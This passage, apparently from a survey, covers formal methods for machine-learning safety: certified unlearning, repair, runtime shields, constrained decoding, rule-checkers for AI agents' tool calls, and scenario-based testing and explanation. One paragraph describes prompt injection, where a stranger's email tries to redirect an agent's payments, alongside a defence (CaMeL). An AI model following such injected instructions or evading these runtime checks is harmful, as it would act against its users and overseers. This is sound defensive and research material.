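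An auditor can easily check the certificate from outside by giving the model the deleted record and seeing whether the answer is wrong. Li and colleagues argue that retraining without the record doesn't allow this check. When they retrained a digit classifier without 300 of its images, its accuracy on those images fell by only 1.3 points, because it could still recognise them from similar ones. PRUNE lowered accuracy on the same images by 98 points without reducing accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10, however, making the model forget 500 photographs lowered test accuracy by 4 points.

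But the classifier retrained without the 300 images still recognised nearly all of them. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model has forgotten something. PRUNE leaves the original weights in place, including everything learned from the deleted records, so removing the patch would restore the old model. Its certificate covers the model's answers about the records, but not whether the records still influence the model.

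### What a repair benchmark would have to measure

Vares and Johnson point out that causal repair has no standard benchmark, which makes its methods hard to compare. Other repair methods are also hard to compare, because each group tends to choose its own faults, test inputs and competing methods.

A benchmark would first have to check that the fault is gone across the whole specification, with a verifier where possible. Otherwise, testers should run new attacks on the repaired model, because rerunning the old counterexamples shows only that the old attack no longer works. For language models, the equivalent is to let the model write its whole answer without help.

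A repair's side effects should be reported separately from how well it fixes the target problem. Sun and colleagues instead add the reduction in the attack's success to the change in accuracy to get a single score. On VGG16 with the pixel patch, SHARPEN scored 88.5 and APRNN 88.1, although SHARPEN lost 11% of the network's accuracy and APRNN left 12% of the attack's success in place. Someone who runs a medical classifier and someone who guards against sabotage would probably choose different methods.

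Tests of a repair should include inputs that resemble the repaired ones but need a different answer. A network repaired on foggy images of the digit eight should be tested on other foggy digits. Tests of a controller should cover whole runs and also measure how well it performs its task. A language model repaired with a new fact should be tested on the consequences of that fact. All of these tests should be repeated after many repairs, since a method that works for one repair may fail on the thousandth.

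Finally, every comparison should include fine-tuning and, where practical, retraining. The settings for fine-tuning and for the new method should be chosen with equal care, using data separate from the final test. Independent testers would also help catch impossible results. In the backdoor experiments, one competitor's reported gain of 19.9% would raise a network's accuracy from 86.9% to above 100%.

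## Can formal rules be enforced while a model runs?

Monitors and shields check a model's outputs one at a time while it runs, instead of changing the model beforehand as repair does. They therefore also work with models that are too large to repair or verify.

A runtime monitor reads the events of a run and stores just enough information to check whether a rule still holds. If a valve must stay closed for three seconds after it closes, the monitor only has to track how long ago it closed. Fisman and Sudit (2025), in *Runtime Consultants*, point out that an alert may come too late, after the violation has happened. Enforcement monitors suppress or delay a program's outputs, but a car or a pump often needs an output immediately. A shield therefore supplies an allowed action at every step. It also blocks any action that breaks no rule now but could make a later violation unavoidable.

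### The shield as a game against the environment

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Their method needs a safety rule in temporal logic and an abstraction of the environment, which is a simplified model of everything the environment might do. It combines the two into a game. The environment and the system take turns, and the system loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. The shield comes from working backwards:

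1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Mark every other state from which the environment can force the game into a dangerous state, whatever the system does.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.
4. The unmarked states are the "winning region". In each of them, allow exactly those actions that stay in the region whatever the environment does.

Suppose that a car is d cells from a wall. At each step it may change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves that many cells. It crashes if d falls below 0. At d = 2 and speed 2, it has three options:

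- If it speeds up to 3, d becomes −1 and it crashes at once.
- If it keeps its speed, d becomes 0. It hasn't hit anything, but the lowest speed it can choose next is 1, so the next move must crash.
- If it slows to 1, d becomes 1, and it can stop on the next step.

The shield therefore allows only slowing down. If the top speed is 3, the first round of step 2 marks the states (d = 0, speed 2), (d = 0, speed 3) and (d = 1, speed 3), because every action from them leads to an immediate crash. The second round adds (d = 2, speed 3), where even slowing down leads to an already marked state. The third round adds no states.

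So far the environment has had no choices. Suppose now that the road may be icy, so the environment can push a moving car one extra cell at any step. At d = 1 and speed 2, the car was safe on a dry road, but now it might slide into the wall while slowing down. The shield therefore now blocks keeping the speed at d = 4 and speed 2, because the car might slide to d = 1. It blocks this even if the road turns out to be dry.

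Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields enforce the rule and interfere as little as possible. Both guarantees are relative to the abstraction. Their example is a tank that holds up to 100 litres. The valve lets in at most 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield blocks attempts to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because 6 more litres could enter before the valve may close. The game used to compute this shield has 602 states.

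A "pre-shield" gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, while a "post-shield" lets the agent choose and replaces any action that isn't allowed. A post-shield can be added to a trained agent without retraining. But an agent that trains with one may never learn to avoid the blocked actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

### Violations, reward and learning speed

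Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a simulated car, the water tank, the Atari game Seaquest and robots in two grid worlds. They report no synthesis time for Seaquest, but the other shields each took at most two seconds to synthesize. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the agent's score stayed about the same.

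A penalty for unsafe actions is a simpler alternative, but it may not be enough. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an agent that lost a point whenever it slipped into lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to collect a reasonable reward but kept slipping in throughout training. With a shield, it had few violations and reached a high reward early.

Shields can speed up learning because the agent doesn't have to discover the dangers itself. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), a delivery drone had to avoid a second drone. In the shield's model, the second drone was trying to hit the first. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a reward similar to the shielded agent's, but it took many times longer and collided often while learning. These results come from games and simulations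 whose rules the researchers knew, which favours shields.

### When some risk is unavoidable

A shield that allows no risk may block nearly every action. If every action carries some risk, the specification is unrealisable, meaning that no such shield exists. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the probability of an accident within a set number of steps is below a threshold. It calculates this probability by assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible after that action.

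Suppose the car has a 10% chance of sliding at each step in which it moves. At d = 3 and speed 2, keeping the speed leads to a crash if the car slides now (10%) or on the next step, while slowing down (10% of the remaining 90%). The total risk is 19%, so a shield with a 5% threshold blocks the action and one with a 20% threshold allows it.

Könighofer and colleagues tested thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5% on a drone flying between buildings in the wind. The unshielded drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest path. The zero-risk shield forced it to fly around a building, which lowered its reward. At 3% and 5%, the drone kept slightly further from the walls, learned faster and earned more reward than without a shield.

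However, a shield that applies a risk threshold to each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues describe a system in which a risky action fails 10% of the time and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield allows the risky action at every step, because the agent could still act safely afterwards. An agent that takes it all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

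Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that in general no shield can both enforce a limit on the probability of harm and leave alone every agent that already meets it. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent acting under chance.) Suppose that chance sends an agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, that each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and that the agent's chance of death must not exceed 50%. An agent that would take the fatal action only in the first room meets the limit, and so does one that would take it only in the second. Because a shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room, it can leave both agents alone only by allowing the fatal action in both rooms. A third agent could then take the fatal action in whichever room it entered and always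 die.

Heck and colleagues therefore give up some permissiveness. Their online shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it also allows the choices it blocked, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. The table shows results for agents trained only for reward. "Standard" is one common type of probabilistic shield, and "allowed" is the share of the agent's actions that the shield left unchanged.

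| Task and risk limit | Failures, no shield | Allowed, zero-risk shield | Standard shield: failures / allowed | Online shield: failures / allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit, 10% | 12.5% | 2% | 0% / 2% | 10.0% / 20% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 4.7% / 84% |
| Small drone task, 20% | 24.0% | 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 54% |
| Large drone task, 20% | 91.2% | 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% |

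In two of these tasks, the standard shield did nothing even though the agent was over the limit. In the large drone task, the standard shield worked better than the online shield, but nothing guaranteed that it would.

Shields usually add little delay. On the small drone task, the zero-risk shield handled about 2,700 decisions per second and the online shield about 700, including the time for the simulation itself. Building the shield is the harder part. Könighofer and colleagues write that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. (The earlier comparison in which repairing a certificate was quicker than shielding used a different kind of shield.)

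### When the environment breaks the assumptions

If the abstraction leaves out the ice, the shield allows the car to stay at speed 2 when d = 3. This is safe on a dry road, but on an icy one the car may slide to d = 0, after which it cannot avoid a crash. The proof that the shield is correct still holds, because it covers only dry roads.

In the shield construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the system automatically wins the game if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, because the system only had to cope with environments that fit the abstraction. Every action counts as safe from then on, so the shield stops blocking anything just when the situation has become unfamiliar. An engineer using such a shield would need to add a fallback.

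*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes checking the environment against the assumptions at every step. If the checker finds a violation, a repair procedure changes the specification so that some system can still meet it in the new conditions, then builds a new shield. Repair can't prevent an accident that has already become unavoidable, and the new specification may be weaker than the old one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends an older design called Simplex, in which a monitor hands control to a simple, verified controller when the learned one seems about to break a constraint.

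Engineers often know what can happen but not how likely it is. They can estimate the probabilities from data, but a shield that treats the estimates as exact may be unsafe. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) calculate a range for each probability and design the shield for the worst case within those ranges. The ranges contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, and when they do, the shield provably keeps the whole run within its risk limit.

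Their shield gives the agent a risk budget and makes it divide that budget among the situations that might come next. In the example with two rooms, the agent must commit in advance to the room where it may take the fatal action. The shield then has the information that was missing in the proof by Heck and colleagues, so it can allow either of the first two agents and still stop the third.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with shields based on plain estimates in media streaming, a grid world and Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The shields based on plain estimates often missed the safety target when they had few or a moderate number of samples. The robust shields met the target every time they could be built, but they earned less reward until they had more data. With very little data, no shield could be built. Each measurement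 used only 15 episodes in each of three training runs, which is too few to detect a risk slightly above the target. The proof is therefore stronger evidence than the test.

This method collects its samples in a simulator before the agent starts to learn. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) instead collects them as the agent learns, and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield can't distinguish an action known to be risky from one that hasn't been tried often enough, so it may block both, and the agent then never gathers the data needed to unblock the second. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent bypass the shield at random on up to 5% of its steps. Without this exception, the agent missed better routes in two of their five environments. The exception also means that the shield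 doesn't fully protect the agent during training.

In one environment, the agent earned rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well and had to avoid falling in. The learned shields in the table differ only in how many steps they look ahead.

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities known, 100 steps | 19.9 | 4.5% |
| Learned, 6 steps | 24.6 | 47.1% |
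| Learned, 100 steps | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| Learned, 200 steps | 1.2 | 1.5% |

The unshielded agent received a penalty for falling in, but the rewards for the checkpoints outweighed it. With 100 steps of lookahead, the learned shield was about as safe as the one that knew the true probabilities, but it reduced the agent's reward by more than half. In another environment, the agent had to choose between two roads that each took 100 steps. Shields with 75 steps of lookahead or less let it take the riskier road, and 40% of its episodes were unsafe, compared with none when the lookahead was 100 steps or more.

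More data about movement won't help a shield if the sensors are wrong. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision", but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If a car's vision network classifies a blocked road as clear, the shield will allow the car to accelerate.

Most shields also enforce only safety properties, which a system violates at a definite moment. "The drone eventually arrives" isn't a safety property, because a drone that hasn't arrived yet still might. But a shield can stop the drone from draining its battery before it arrives.

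### Constraining what a language model can write

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one. Constrained decoding adds a parser that identifies the tokens that could still lead to a text that fits a given grammar. Before picking, the program sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities so they sum to one. This is a pre-shield in which the state is the text so far and the actions are tokens.

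Suppose a language model controls the brake from the earlier sections, and the grammar accepts only the word "brake" followed by a number from 0 to 1. The model can't output "slow down a bit" or a force of 1.7, but it can still output a force of 0.1 right in front of an obstacle, because that output has the correct form. If the program also receives the distance x, it can switch to a stricter grammar whenever x is at most 0.3 and accept only forces of at least 0.5. The guarantee then covers the braking rule too, as long as the distance is correct and the model finishes its output before reaching its length limit.

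For most tasks, nobody can write a grammar that accepts only correct answers. In the LTLGuard tests, more than half of the well-formed formulas were still wrong. Richer constraints can rule out more mistakes. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), Mündler, He and colleagues also enforced the type rules of a programming language, which forbid, for example, passing text to a function that takes a number. This cut compilation errors by more than half, although a program that compiles can still do the wrong thing.

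Constraints can also change which valid answer the model gives, as Park, Wang and colleagues showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). Suppose a model starts its text with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and that only 1% of the texts starting with A are valid, while all of those starting with B are. About 8% of the model's valid texts then start with A. But constrained decoding still starts with A 90% of the time, because it picks the first token without accounting for how likely a valid continuation is. It then forces an ending that has low probability under the model. The paper proposes a method that gradually corrects for this by tracking which beginnings tend to fail.

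### Rules for an agent's tool calls

A language-model agent acts by calling tools that run commands, send e-mails or move a robot's arm. A program can read the name and arguments of each call before executing it, so tool calls are a natural place to enforce rules.

*AgentSpec* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, is a language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. For example, when an agent is about to delete a file, a rule could check whether the file is outside the project folder and, if so, require the user's approval. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a different action, or have the language model reconsider.

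In tests, the rules prevented unsafe behaviour by agents that run code in more than 90% of cases. They stopped every hazardous action by simulated household robots and made self-driving cars obey traffic laws in every test. The checks took milliseconds. These results are strong, but a hand-written rule covers only the dangers its author thought of, and a benchmark of known dangers can't show how many others exist.

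Rules that a language model wrote did less well. The rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for the household robots caught 71% of the hazards, and about 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous. Its rules for code identified 87% of the risky code, and its driving rules prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios. Newer models would probably write better rules.

AgentSpec mostly judges the action that the agent is about to take. Suppose that an agent must restart any service within ten minutes of stopping it, and needs a manager's approval to start one. Stopping a service breaks neither rule, but if the manager is away, the agent will soon have to break one. After stopping the service, the agent is like the car at d = 0 and speed 2. A shield would have blocked the step that led there, but it would need a model of how the environment, including the manager, responds. Such models rarely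 exist for the open-ended settings in which agents work.

*Pro2Guard* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, tries to learn a model of this kind from records of earlier runs. It groups situations into a limited number of states, estimates how often each state leads to another, and intervenes when the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. With low thresholds, it intervened early in up to 94% of unsafe household tasks. Agents still completed up to 80% of their tasks, but under different settings, so the results don't show that one setting achieves both. The predictions also depend on new runs resembling the recorded ones.

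Other rules concern where data comes from. For example, an agent that reads e-mail should not let instructions in a stranger's message decide where it sends money. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any untrusted data. As the program runs, CaMeL records the origin of every value and checks it against a policy before each tool call. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with a proof that the policy held, compared with 84% for a system without this protection.

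### Harms that rules can describe

With the rules that work, a program can decide from the call, its arguments and the earlier calls whether the agent has broken them. Such rules can limit spending, forbid access to certain files, require approval before an action, or stop data from leaving a company. For a robot or a car, they can also set limits on distance and speed, if the sensors are reliable.

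Many other harms depend on what a text means or what happens after someone reads it. An e-mail to a customer can have an approved recipient and still be misleading. A medical answer may be right for one patient and dangerous for another, even though the tool call looks the same. Formal rules against such harms are hard to write because nobody has a formula for "misleading" that a program could apply to the words, just as engineers had no way to define a pedestrian in pixels.

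If there is no formula for whether an e-mail is misleading, an engineer can enforce a broader rule, such as a ban on all e-mails to customers, but this also blocks useful ones. Alternatively, the engineer can have a second language model judge whether each message is misleading. The system will then block every message that the second model rejects, but there is no proof that the model's judgments are correct.

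## Can formal methods improve testing and explanation?

Many learned systems are too large to verify, and a shield or monitor can enforce only rules that a program can check. Engineers still have to test these systems and work out why they fail, and formal tools can help with both.

### Searching for a crash

Falsification is a search for a run that breaks a property. The engineer first describes a family of situations in a scenario language such as Scenic. A Scenic program fixes some details and gives the others a range or a probability distribution. A program for bumper-to-bumper traffic might specify how the gaps between cars vary and pick the location at random from the three-lane roads in a city. A tool then chooses concrete values, simulates the run and calculates the temporal property's score, which is negative if the run broke the property.

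The search can use the score to decide where to look next. In the braking example, the score leads the search towards larger distances, where the network brakes too weakly. Random sampling would do about as well in this example because the network fails on half of the range. The score helps more when failures are rare, though the search can still get stuck at a low score that isn't a failure.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked whether failures in a simulator also happen to a real car. Their car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, and had to turn right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The Scenic program varied three things: when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The property required the centres of the car and the pedestrian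 to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. (The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre.)

Fremont and colleagues ran 1,294 simulations drawn at random, and about 2% broke the property. Their tool can also choose tests to minimise the score. They used the scores to choose seven cases for a test track in California, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
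|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, far from failures | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulated failures recurred in 5 of 8 runs (63%), including one collision, and simulated successes recurred in 14 of 15 (93%). If the 23 runs were independent, a split this clear would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the runs were repeats of only seven cases, all from one scenario with one car.

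The simulator was much better at picking out dangerous cases than at predicting distances. In one case the simulated car came no closer than 5.85 metres to the pedestrian, but the real one came within 1.94 metres. In another, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs, partly because someone had to start the dummy by hand. When Fremont and colleagues then fed the timings from four track runs back into the simulator, the simulated and real paths still differed too much for a proof about the simulation to apply to the car.

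The track runs also helped the researchers find out what had gone wrong. They attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, because the car kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another, the software predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision happened after the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

A failure on the track is strong evidence of a fault, and engineers can try to reproduce the recorded case. Passing is weaker evidence of safety. The 2% isn't an accident rate, because the researchers chose the ranges and real pedestrians' hesitation doesn't follow a uniform distribution. The search also covers only the situations that the program describes, so a thousand safe turns past one pedestrian don't show whether a turn would be safe with two pedestrians or in rain.

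More recent work aims to make it easier to turn a description into a test. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) starts from OpenSCENARIO DSL, another scenario language, and uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver looks for arrangements that satisfy stated rules. It also uses motion planning and runtime monitoring. This kind of testing still happens in a simulator, so engineers would need track experiments to find out which failures are real.

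### Does it help to switch on more neurons?

Falsification doesn't tell engineers when they have tested enough. For ordinary software, they often measure code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests have run. A line that no test has run may hide a bug. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, which runs much the same code on every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed counting neurons:

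neuron coverage = neurons that exceed a threshold on at least one test input / all neurons

Tests can reach full coverage without finding a network's faults. The braking network has one ReLU, which a single test at x = 0.1 switches on. Coverage is then 100%, but the test misses every distance at which the network brakes too weakly.

In *DeepXplore*, the 10,000 MNIST digit test images activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks. The tool generated new images that activated more neurons and made similar networks disagree with each other. When networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to specify the right answer.

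*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that coverage-guided testing tools probably found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, and that coverage itself contributed little.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how neuron coverage correlated with three qualities of a good test set. They added a term to two standard adversarial attacks to push more neurons above the coverage threshold, then generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks. They counted correlations of 0.7 or higher as strong.

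| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fooled the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images looked | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the predictions covered the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The first result is partly due to the design, because the added term competes with the attack. As the researchers gave the term more weight, the attack's average success fell from 65% to 35%. Another way of raising coverage might do less harm, so Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined images from *DeepXplore* and a similar tool, DeepTest. They found no strong positive link between coverage and faults there either. Many of these images were driving scenes that had been turned completely white but kept the original steering angle as the right answer.

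Harel-Canada and colleagues also explain why high coverage can be a poor goal. Suppose one neuron responds to cars and another to stop signs. A single image with both covers both neurons, so a tool that maximises coverage need not test a stop sign on an empty road. Some classes also activate more neurons than others. In one test set with 30 images of each digit, raising coverage by about 40% led the network to classify 45% of the images as eights. They argue that coverage shouldn't be the objective for generating tests, but do not claim that it is useless.

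Other researchers responded by designing better criteria, and the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists criteria published as late as 2024. NLC, a prominent example from 2023, uses no threshold and measures how widely neurons' outputs vary, both separately and together.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC doesn't behave like a coverage measure. NLC is based on the variance of neuron outputs, so adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. If the smaller outputs come first, all four tests count and the result is 62.5, whereas if the larger ones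 come first, the smaller ones are ignored and it stays at 100. On real networks, shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.4%. NLC also has no maximum, so it can't be used to decide when to stop testing.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, separated the effect of errors on coverage from the effect of new text. They tested several coverage criteria on language models such as BERT and Llama 2, adding sentences with typos that were either harmless or changed the model's answer. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did. Sentences that changed the answer raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the harmless ones, so nearly all of the increase came from the text being new. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more errors, by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according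 to the introduction.

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, it ranked a varied set of texts above sets of slightly altered copies of a few texts. This result is still open to dispute, because Kim and colleagues criticise the work on NLC for making the same kind of comparison. They found that noisy copies of 100 well-chosen photographs could keep most of the variety of a full test set, as measured by the network's activity.

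I think coverage can currently show, at most, that a set of tests may be too uniform. High coverage isn't evidence of safety, because coverage isn't measured against any requirement the network should meet. Most studies also count only adversarial inputs as faults, while developers also worry about mistakes in code and training settings. Kim and colleagues point out that the field still has no comprehensive benchmark of real faults, and suggest using deliberately damaged networks until one exists.

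### Which inputs are enough?

When a test does find a failure, engineers want to know what in the input caused it. A short program extracted from a network would explain all of its behaviour, but few networks allow this. A formal explanation covers a single prediction. It is a set of input features that guarantees the prediction as long as they keep their values, whatever the other features do within an allowed range. For a network f, an input x and a set of features S, this means that

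for every allowed x′ that agrees with x on S, f(x′) = f(x)

Take a model with three yes-or-no features that outputs

x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)

At the input (1, 1, 0), the output is 1. Fixing x₁ and x₂ at 1 guarantees this output for any value of x₃. Neither is enough alone, because x₂ and x₃ could both be 0 if only x₁ is fixed, and x₁ could be 0 if only x₂ is fixed. Fixing x₁ and x₃ doesn't work either, because x₃ is 0 here and x₂ could become 0 too. The explanation is therefore x₁ and x₂.

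A prediction can have several explanations of different sizes. For the model "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" at (1, 1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, but so do x₂ and x₃ together. Neither feature can be dropped from the second set, yet it isn't the smallest explanation. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes explanations from which no feature can be dropped from those that are the smallest possible. The standard algorithms for general networks guarantee only the first kind.

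### How attribution scores differ

Most explanation tools instead give each feature a score for its influence. Shapley values, which also serve to rank neurons for repair, are a common choice. For the first model at (1, 1, 0), the result depends on what the method assumes about features whose values it leaves out:

| Assumption about missing features | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be 0 or 1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | −0.08 |
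| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the first row, x₃ gets a negative score because a value of 0 makes an output of 1 less likely when x₂ is unknown. But once x₁ and x₂ are fixed, x₃ has no effect, so the −0.08 doesn't mean that changing x₃ alone could alter this prediction. Both rows correctly measure average influence, but they don't show which features are enough to determine the prediction.

Scores for real networks are often approximations as well, so researchers have to test how faithful they are. Tao and Thakur edited networks to produce chosen scores, and warned that scores can be manipulated. A formal explanation comes with a proof about the network itself, so it avoids both problems if the verifier is sound.

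### What the proof costs

The usual way to find a formal explanation is to fix every feature, then free them one at a time. After each step, a verifier checks whether the prediction can now change. If it can, the feature is fixed again and stays in the explanation. Testing the features separately to save time doesn't work, because features that are each safe to free alone may not be safe to free together. In the model "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)" at (1, 1, 1), either x₂ or x₃ can vary without changing the prediction, but not both. The explanation therefore depends on the order in which features are freed. If x₂ is freed first, x₃ has to stay.

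Checking whether a subset of a digit image's 784 pixels is sufficient to explain a network's prediction is a verification problem. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that such checks are NP-complete and speeds them up by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network's outputs enclose those of the original, so an explanation sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

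Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free many pixels at once. They calculate how much each pixel could help each wrong class catch up with the right one, and treat the current lead as a budget. In an example based on theirs, the lead is 10 over class A and 20 over class B:

| Pixel | Most it can add to A | Most it can add to B | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
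| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The method frees pixel 3 first because it uses the smallest share, and then pixel 1. Together they use 5 of the 10 and 11 of the 20. Freeing pixel 2 as well would take A to 12, over its limit of 10, so pixel 2 stays in the explanation. The method then recalculates the bounds and tries again. Because the bounds can be too conservative, the explanation may include unnecessary pixels, which the exact tool VERIX+ can remove afterwards.

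The next table shows the average number of features in an explanation and the time to find it. The networks classify digits or traffic signs. Each pixel could change by up to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs.

| Network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
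| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. But these networks are tiny. The first has about 8,000 parameters, while the image classifiers that APRNN repaired had at least 60 million. Boumazouza and colleagues also explained predictions of a compact residual network on CIFAR-10 photographs, and they believe they are the first to do this for such a complex architecture. Methods that rely only on exact solvers can't handle that network, but FAME's bounds become looser as networks get deeper.

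An explanation with 225 of 784 pixels is also hard for a reader to take in. The averages leave out images with an empty explanation, where the network is already robust and every pixel can vary within the allowed range without changing the answer. If the range is wider, the smallest explanation stays the same size or grows.

Such an explanation can still expose a fault. If the pixels that guarantee the label "stop sign" all lie in the sky behind the sign, the network is relying on the background. If they lie on the sign, that is mildly reassuring, but only for this photograph and for changes of at most 0.01 per pixel. It doesn't show that the label is right, because a misclassified photograph also has a formal explanation with an equally valid proof.

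## How good is the evidence that these methods make systems safer?

A proof makes a system safer only if the proved property matters in practice and still holds when the system is in use. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed experimental studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. They searched four digital libraries, found 916 papers and kept 46, which they sorted into eight categories:

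| Category | Studies |
|---|---|
| Reachability (calculating every possible output) | 12 |
| Verification with logic solvers | 11 |
| Model checking | 9 |
| Run-time verification | 7 |
| Integer programming | 4 |
| Shielding | 1 |
| Control barrier functions | 1 |
| Risk verification | 1 |

Most of the studies therefore check whether a model has a property. No category covers specification or repair, partly because of the search terms. A paper had to match a phrase such as "formal verification", "temporal logic" or "reactive synthesis", as well as terms for testing and for safety-critical systems, and "repair" was not a search term. Sotoudeh and Thakur's 2021 paper on repair was within the period and in one of the four libraries, that of the Association for Computing Machinery, but it isn't among the 46 studies.

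Newcomb and Ochoa found that the studies concentrated on small and medium-sized networks. Many used only small benchmarks from a single field, without real-world validation. Nearly all applied formal methods after training. This finding may also depend on the search, because none of the eight categories covers certified training, which builds a verifier's bounds into training. Only seven of the 46 papers fully discussed their limitations, and six did so in part.

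### What each method guarantees

The table compares the methods' guarantees. Every guarantee also assumes that the specification is what people wanted and that the software has no bugs.

| Method | What it guarantees | For which inputs or runs | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating requirements, training with a logic penalty, heuristic repair, model editing, coverage | Nothing | – | – |
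| Mining a rule from a network | The network gives the stated output | Every input that fits the rule | Exact arithmetic |
| Certified training, checked afterwards | The property holds | The region around each checked input | Exact arithmetic |
| Constraint layer | The output satisfies a formula | Every input | The layer's calculation is accurate enough |
| Synthesised program | The program meets its specification | Every input the specification covers | The program runs as the verifier modelled it |
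| Certificate for a controller | The system stays safe or reaches its target | Every start in the proved region | The equations of motion and the sensors are right |
| Provable repair | The repaired network meets the property | The listed points or regions | Exact arithmetic |
| Monitor | It reports violations of the rule | The run so far | The measurements are right |
| Shield | No violation, or a limited risk of one | Every run that fits the environment model | The model and the sensors are right |
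| Constrained decoding | The text fits the grammar | Every finished output | The model finishes within its length limit |
| Rules for tool calls | No call that breaks a rule goes ahead | Every call the checker sees | The agent can't act in any other way |
| Falsification | Any failure found is a failure in the simulator | The tested runs | The simulator resembles the world |
| Formal explanation | The prediction can't change while the listed features stay fixed | An allowed range around one input | Exact arithmetic |

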